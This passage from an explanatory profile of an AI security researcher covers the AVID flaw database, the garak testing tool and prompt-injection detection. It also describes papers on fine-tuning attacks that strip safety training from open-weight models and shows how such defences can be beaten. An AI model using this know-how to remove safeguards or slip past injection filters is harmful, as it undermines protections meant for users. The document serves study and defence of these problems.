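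The growth was narrower than the number of reports suggests. Many come from garak, a program that runs a set of tests on a language model, and each test becomes a separate report. On 17 March alone, 75 consecutive garak reports concerned a single model, Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct. These reports are "measurements", which don't have to meet any threshold of seriousness, so the total of seven hundred is not a count of serious failures.

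The rebuilt database accepts no new vulnerability records for now. Majumdar's reason is that the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability, and he wants to work with other organisations on one. Existing definitions do differ. AVID treats a vulnerability as a recurring failure, while *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, defines it as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The study defines a "hazard" in the same words and distinguishes the two terms by which profession uses them.

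The line between AVID's two categories, reports and vulnerabilities, had also blurred in practice. Two ChatGPT failures from 2023 appear in both, under identical titles. Even so, the pause in new vulnerability records leaves users to work out for themselves which of the hundreds of reports describe the same underlying problem.

Majumdar also dropped the idea of a single taxonomy. AVID's scheme is now one of several in a library, and an organisation can classify the same records by its own categories. He argued that no single scheme would suit security teams, policy teams and engineers, because they think about risk differently.

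### Red teaming and policy

In August 2023 AVID worked with AI Village, a community of AI security enthusiasts, on a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference. According to AVID's review, it partnered "to organize the largest ever AI red teaming event". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Borhane Blili-Hamelin* describes AVID more modestly, as a "community partner organization" whose work Blili-Hamelin coordinated. Neither account mentions a separate role for Majumdar.

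Two months earlier, ARVA had answered questions about AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy. Representing ARVA, Anderson, Blili-Hamelin, Butters and Majumdar answered two of the agency's 34 questions, as Anderson explains in *ARVA Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*.

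They mainly proposed copying what works in computer security, where a standard naming system and a central public database let people share information about flaws. An AI version would need a comprehensive taxonomy, severity scores, software that companies could connect to, and a fair process for deciding what counts as a vulnerability. AVID has made progress on the first three, but the pause on vulnerability records suggests that the fourth is the hardest.

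In the reply, ARVA also recommended telling the company about a flaw before making it public, if there is evidence that the company will take the report seriously and fix the problem. When someone wants to go public without warning the company, ARVA said, an independent body should weigh the ethics of doing so. That body would also explain flaws to the people they affect. ARVA did not claim that such a body existed, and the proposal depends heavily on someone creating one.

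ARVA later supported an open letter that asked AI companies to protect outside researchers who test their systems in good faith. Such researchers can lose their accounts or face lawsuits for breaking a company's terms of service. Blili-Hamelin co-wrote the letter and the accompanying research paper, and the Magic Grant paid for some of the time. Majumdar wrote the announcement, *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, with Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and four others.

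NIST (2024), the US standards agency, listed ARVA among the first members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium. The members ranged from Anthropic and Apple to a trade union institute, so the listing shows that ARVA took part but is little evidence of its influence.

### Who uses AVID?

Other developers have built AVID into their tools. The scanner garak can convert its results into AVID's format, according to garak's *report (AVID)*. Giskard, which makes testing software, labels the problems its scanner finds with AVID's categories by default, according to Giskard's *AVID*. These tools show that developers have adopted the format and the taxonomy, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone consults the database or has fixed a flaw because of it. Users can describe how they have used AVID on its entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but the entry shows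 no examples.

AVID also hasn't become the central collection that ARVA argued for. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including AVID, and found that they collect different information, classify it differently and often don't share it. A researcher who finds a flaw affecting several companies may have to fill in a separate form for each.

According to the survey, AVID accepts reports about any company's system and makes them public. Its form has at most 19 fields, six of them required, compared with 53 for MITRE ATLAS. But AVID doesn't accept anonymous reports, and it is one of four systems in the survey that don't coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report.

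Majumdar's rebuild addresses part of this. Almost all of AVID's early contributors found its form a chore, he wrote, so a new tool drafts a report from a single web address. Other tools import records from MITRE ATLAS and the US government's database of software flaws. These imports bring scattered records together for readers, but a researcher who finds a new flaw still has to find and notify the companies it affects.

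Longpre and colleagues' system, FLARE-AI, is meant to solve that problem by preparing one report for many recipients, including AVID. Butters co-authored their paper, and the 49 experts they consulted included three people from ARVA and AVID. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), FLARE-AI could deliver reports directly to only a few organisations when it launched in July 2026. Researchers still had to download the report and send it to the rest themselves.

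## What has he done at Vijil, in language-model research and at IIM Bangalore?

Majumdar moved from GEICO to Vijil in 2023 and was Vijil's head of AI until 2025. The company sells tools for testing and protecting AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Most of his papers from this period are about language models, and several deal with problems that Vijil's products are meant to solve.

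### Vijil

Majumdar founded Vijil with Vin Sharma, its chief executive. In its November 2025 funding announcement, Vijil named only Sharma as a founder and said that "senior leaders from AWS", Amazon's cloud business, started the company. That description is odd for Majumdar, because his Amazon job was at Twitch, but his CV and IIM Bangalore both call him a co-founder.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Agentic resiliency startup Vijil raises $17M to safeguard AI agents continuously* (2025), Vijil offers agent templates for fields such as human resources and law, and custom tests that developers can run before release. Once an agent is in use, Vijil's software monitors it, audits it regularly and tries to block prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model ignore its instructions. The software also produces compliance documents for rules such as the EU's AI Act.

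Vijil gives each agent a "trust score" based on its test results and on the defences the customer has put in place. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than good test results alone would be.

Vijil raised $6 million in July 2024, according to FinSMEs' *Vijil Raises $6M in Seed Funding* (2024). Its investors and advisers included Leon Derczynski of NVIDIA, lead author of the paper on the testing program garak. The company raised another $17 million in November 2025, bringing the total to $23 million, according to Arghire's *AI Agent Security Firm Vijil Raises $17 Million*.

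Vijil says that customers deploy trusted agents "75% faster" with its product. Its evidence is a statement by an executive at one customer, SmartRecruiters, that releasing an agent now takes six weeks instead of six months. That is about 75% less time, but the statement is a testimonial in a press release, and it covers how fast the customer releases agents, not how often those agents fail.

None of these accounts describes what Majumdar built at Vijil, so his papers are a better guide to his work there.

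### Do models give the same answer twice?

When researchers asked Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, "When is the Earth closest to the Sun?", it correctly answered January. When they asked "At what point is the Earth nearest to the Sun?", it answered July. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of poor semantic consistency. A model is semantically consistent if it gives answers with the same meaning to questions with the same meaning.

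Majumdar had worked on this problem since 2022 with Harsh Raj and Domenic Rosati, two students he advised. Earlier measures mostly checked whether answers used the same words, which fails for longer answers because people can express the same idea in many ways. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, compared meanings instead. For $n$ answers $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ to different wordings of a question, the version of the measure in the 2025 paper is

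$$\mathrm{Cons}(Y) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} s(y_i, y_j),$$

where $s$ scores how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. If four of five answers agree completely and the fifth contradicts them, 12 of the 20 ordered pairs match and the score is 0.6. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 1, so the measure says nothing about accuracy.

In the 2022 study, measures based on meaning agreed with human judgements better than word matching did. According to Majumdar's CV, the study won the best paper award at a machine learning safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A follow-up, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023), added a measure that groups answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups.

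Chain of Guidance, the method in the 2025 paper, tries to improve consistency:

1. A language model rewrites a question in several ways, for example by using synonyms or changing the sentence structure.
2. The model being tested answers each version.
3. It shortens each answer to one or two words.
4. For each version of the question, it picks the best answer from a list of all the short answers plus the original answer.

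The researchers tried this on nine models with 817 questions, each in five wordings. Consistency rose in all nine models. GPT-4's score went from 48 to 90 out of 100, and the smallest Llama 2 model's went from 22 to 48. Some of this improvement is automatic, because answers chosen from one short list are more likely to match than answers written freely.

Running all these steps for every question would be slow, so Raj and colleagues also used the results as training data. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, while a cheaper method called LoRA trains a small addition to the model. These are the consistency scores for Llama 3 8B, from 0 to 1, on questions of the same kind as the training data:

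| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Fine-tuned without Chain of Guidance | 0.236 | 0.501 |
| Fine-tuned with Chain of Guidance | 0.270 | 0.531 |

Raj and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that the fine-tuned models are "more than twice as consistent" as the originals. That is true of their best result, but about 90 per cent of the gain came from full fine-tuning and only about 10 per cent from Chain of Guidance. Full fine-tuning also did more damage to the models' other abilities, and they recommend using their method with LoRA, where the total gain is small.

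They also had human judges check whether the answers were correct. A Llama 2 model trained with LoRA and Chain of Guidance got 53.1 per cent right, up from 49.9 per cent before training, and was also more consistent. LoRA alone had already raised accuracy to 52.3 per cent.

### Can a released model resist harmful training?

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone can download and change their learned parameters, and the developer has no control over them after release. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but seems to leave much of the ability to fulfill them in place, and a fairly small amount of further training can bring it back.

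Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove the information that harmful training would reuse. Majumdar was seventh of the ten authors. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into a set of numbers called a representation. The method trains the model, before release, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

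The first term is the model's error on harmless text, so keeping it low preserves ordinary abilities. The second measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. The third is the error on harmful text, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms.

In the original experiments, an automatic classifier rated the harmfulness of a Llama 2 chat model's answers at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. After six simulated attacks of varying strength, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the defended one between 0.08 and 0.13. Extra safety training of the usual kind gave no protection, and scores were about 0.75. The defended model lost at most two percentage points on standard tests of ability and could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before.

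The researchers also tested their explanation of why the defence worked. When they left the model's earliest layers unchanged, the protection disappeared, which supports their view that a defence has to reach deep into the network.

They acknowledged that more intensive training could still defeat the method, and so could a set of harmful questions from a different source. The second weakness is serious because a developer can't know what data an attacker will use. The idea behind the method has lasted better than the method itself. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents Representation Noising as a shift from keeping a model's outputs safe to removing what an attacker could recover.

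Two years later, Rosati, Majumdar and five others tested Representation Noising again, along with other defences. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), they found that all the earlier methods failed against ordinary fine-tuning once they varied how the training was done. Representation Noising slowed relearning only slightly in most of these tests. They also point out that no existing method came with a mathematical guarantee.

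Their own method, SpecDef, does have one, for attackers who don't try to get around it. Training a model is like walking downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. The more sharply the surface curves, the smaller each step must be to avoid overshooting. If $L$ is the maximum curvature, a safe step size is about $1/L$. SpecDef changes the model's parameters to make $L$ enormous while keeping the model's answers almost exactly the same. Small steps then have no practical effect, and larger ones wreck the model. In the main tests, SpecDef worked against every training setup the researchers tried, once they set its strength high enough.

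SpecDef also blocks harmless training, which Representation Noising was designed to avoid. This is a drawback because many people choose open-weight models so that they can adapt them.

The more important result is a proof that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by making the model larger, with the resources needed growing only in proportion to the increase in size. This applies to a broad class of defences that slow training down, including SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods can help prevent people from removing safeguards by accident and can deter attackers with little skill or money, but would not stop a well-funded attacker such as a state. They suggest looking at other approaches, such as security built into hardware.

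The proof depends on standard assumptions about how networks behave, and it doesn't rule out every defence. But it is a good reason not to rely on this kind of protection when deciding whether a dangerous model is safe to release. In 2025, Majumdar, Rosati and four others presented a workshop paper called *Locking Open-Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, but by the following February the title began with "Limits".

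### Testing models with garak

Majumdar also worked on garak, which produced many of AVID's reports. He is the fourth of five authors of the paper that describes it, by Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*. The program has four main parts:

- A generator is the system under test, which can be any program that returns text.
- A probe sends it prompts meant to bring out one kind of failure.
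- A detector judges the replies.
- A buff alters the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them, to see whether the result changes.

One probe, for instance, asks the model for programming help. The detector then checks whether the software packages the model recommends exist. An invented name is a security risk because an attacker could publish malicious software under it, and users who followed the model's advice would install it.

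Fixed lists of prompts become less useful as developers train their models to handle them. So garak also includes a small language model that holds a conversation with the system and adapts to its replies. In tests designed to provoke toxic language, all seven models produced some. The share of toxic replies ranged from 1 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 27 per cent for OPT, an older open model.

Derczynski and colleagues warn against using garak's results as a benchmark, because whether an output counts as a failure depends on what the system is for, and new kinds of attack keep appearing. Vijil's trust score is in some tension with this warning, since it reduces an agent's security to a single rating. Vijil could fairly reply that its customers run tests chosen for their own agents, which is closer to what the paper recommends than a public ranking would be.

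The program's probes were also only in English when the paper appeared, and its detectors make mistakes. It doesn't check the software around a model, such as the controls on who has permission to do what.

### Detecting prompt injection

In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) built a filter that examines a prompt before it reaches the model. They collected 467,057 different prompts from public datasets, 23.5 per cent of them malicious. They turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that represents its meaning, and trained standard classifiers on these embeddings to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

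The best combination had an AUC of 0.764, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Four existing detectors scored between 0.500 and 0.594 on the same prompts. The new classifier had an advantage, though, because it had trained on 80 per cent of the same collection. About 97 per cent of that collection, before duplicates were removed, came from one dataset, so the classifier might do much worse on attacks from elsewhere.

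The paper also reports precision and recall of about 0.87, but the filter almost certainly doesn't catch 87 per cent of attacks. The published scores fit together closely if precision and recall are averages over malicious and harmless prompts and the AUC comes from the classifier's yes-or-no decisions. In that case, the best classifier caught about 56 per cent of malicious prompts and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of harmless ones. Ayub and Majumdar don't report these two rates, but the same interpretation fits the scores of their other two types of classifier. A filter like this could be useful as one layer of defence, but not as the only one.

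Ayub and Majumdar tested only direct attacks, in which the malicious text is in the user's prompt. They left indirect attacks for later work. In these, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads, which matters more for agents because they read so much outside material. Google's researchers studied indirect attacks in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) and found that a detector needs training specifically on prompt injection to keep false alarms low, which supports building a specialised classifier.

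### Should red teaming cover whole systems?

Both garak and the prompt filter deal with a model's input and output text. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that testing of this kind is too narrow. They trace red teaming back to Prussian war games and say that its purpose was to challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone carried it out. They argue that AI companies mostly use the term for attacking a model they have already built.

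They want red teams to examine a system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. A team might ask at inception whether the problem needs AI, and check at retirement what private data remains in backups. Teams would still test the model itself, and each kind of work would guide the other. They also want red teams to include lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the relevant field, and to look for failures that arise only when several agents interact.

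It's a sensible list, and a model that passes its tests can still be part of a badly designed system. But the list goes beyond the usual definition of red teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a 2023 US executive order that called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Much of what Majumdar and his co-authors propose is what other organisations would call risk management or auditing. *Reality Check* (2025) treats red teaming as a complement to other kinds of evaluation, so red teaming could stay narrow as long as someone does the other evaluations.

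A wider scope could also make red teaming vaguer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) recommends that each exercise specify what it is testing, which threat and vulnerability it is looking for, and what would count as success. That is much harder for a question like whether a project should exist. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that companies already use red teaming to reassure the public. A vague exercise would be easier to use that way. Both papers came out before Majumdar's, so neither is a reply to it.

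Majumdar and colleagues concede that methods from computer security may not carry over to AI, that companies would have to reorganise, and that many of the necessary tools don't exist yet. They also present no trial of their framework. It is still unclear whether the framework finds more problems than ordinary testing, and at what cost.

### The move to IIM Bangalore

Majumdar joined IIM Bangalore on 19 January 2026, less than two months after Vijil announced its $17 million round. Neither his CV nor the institute gives a reason for the move. He holds a research chair for young faculty there until 2028. In 2024 he won an early career award from the International Indian Statistical Association, where he also served as co-secretary.

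IIM Bangalore says he is particularly interested in "the theoretical foundations of AI security and alignment". The paper on the limits of open-weight defences fits that interest well, and his faculty profile lists it as a working paper. It is dated 24 February, five weeks after he arrived, so much of the research must have been done while he was still at Vijil.
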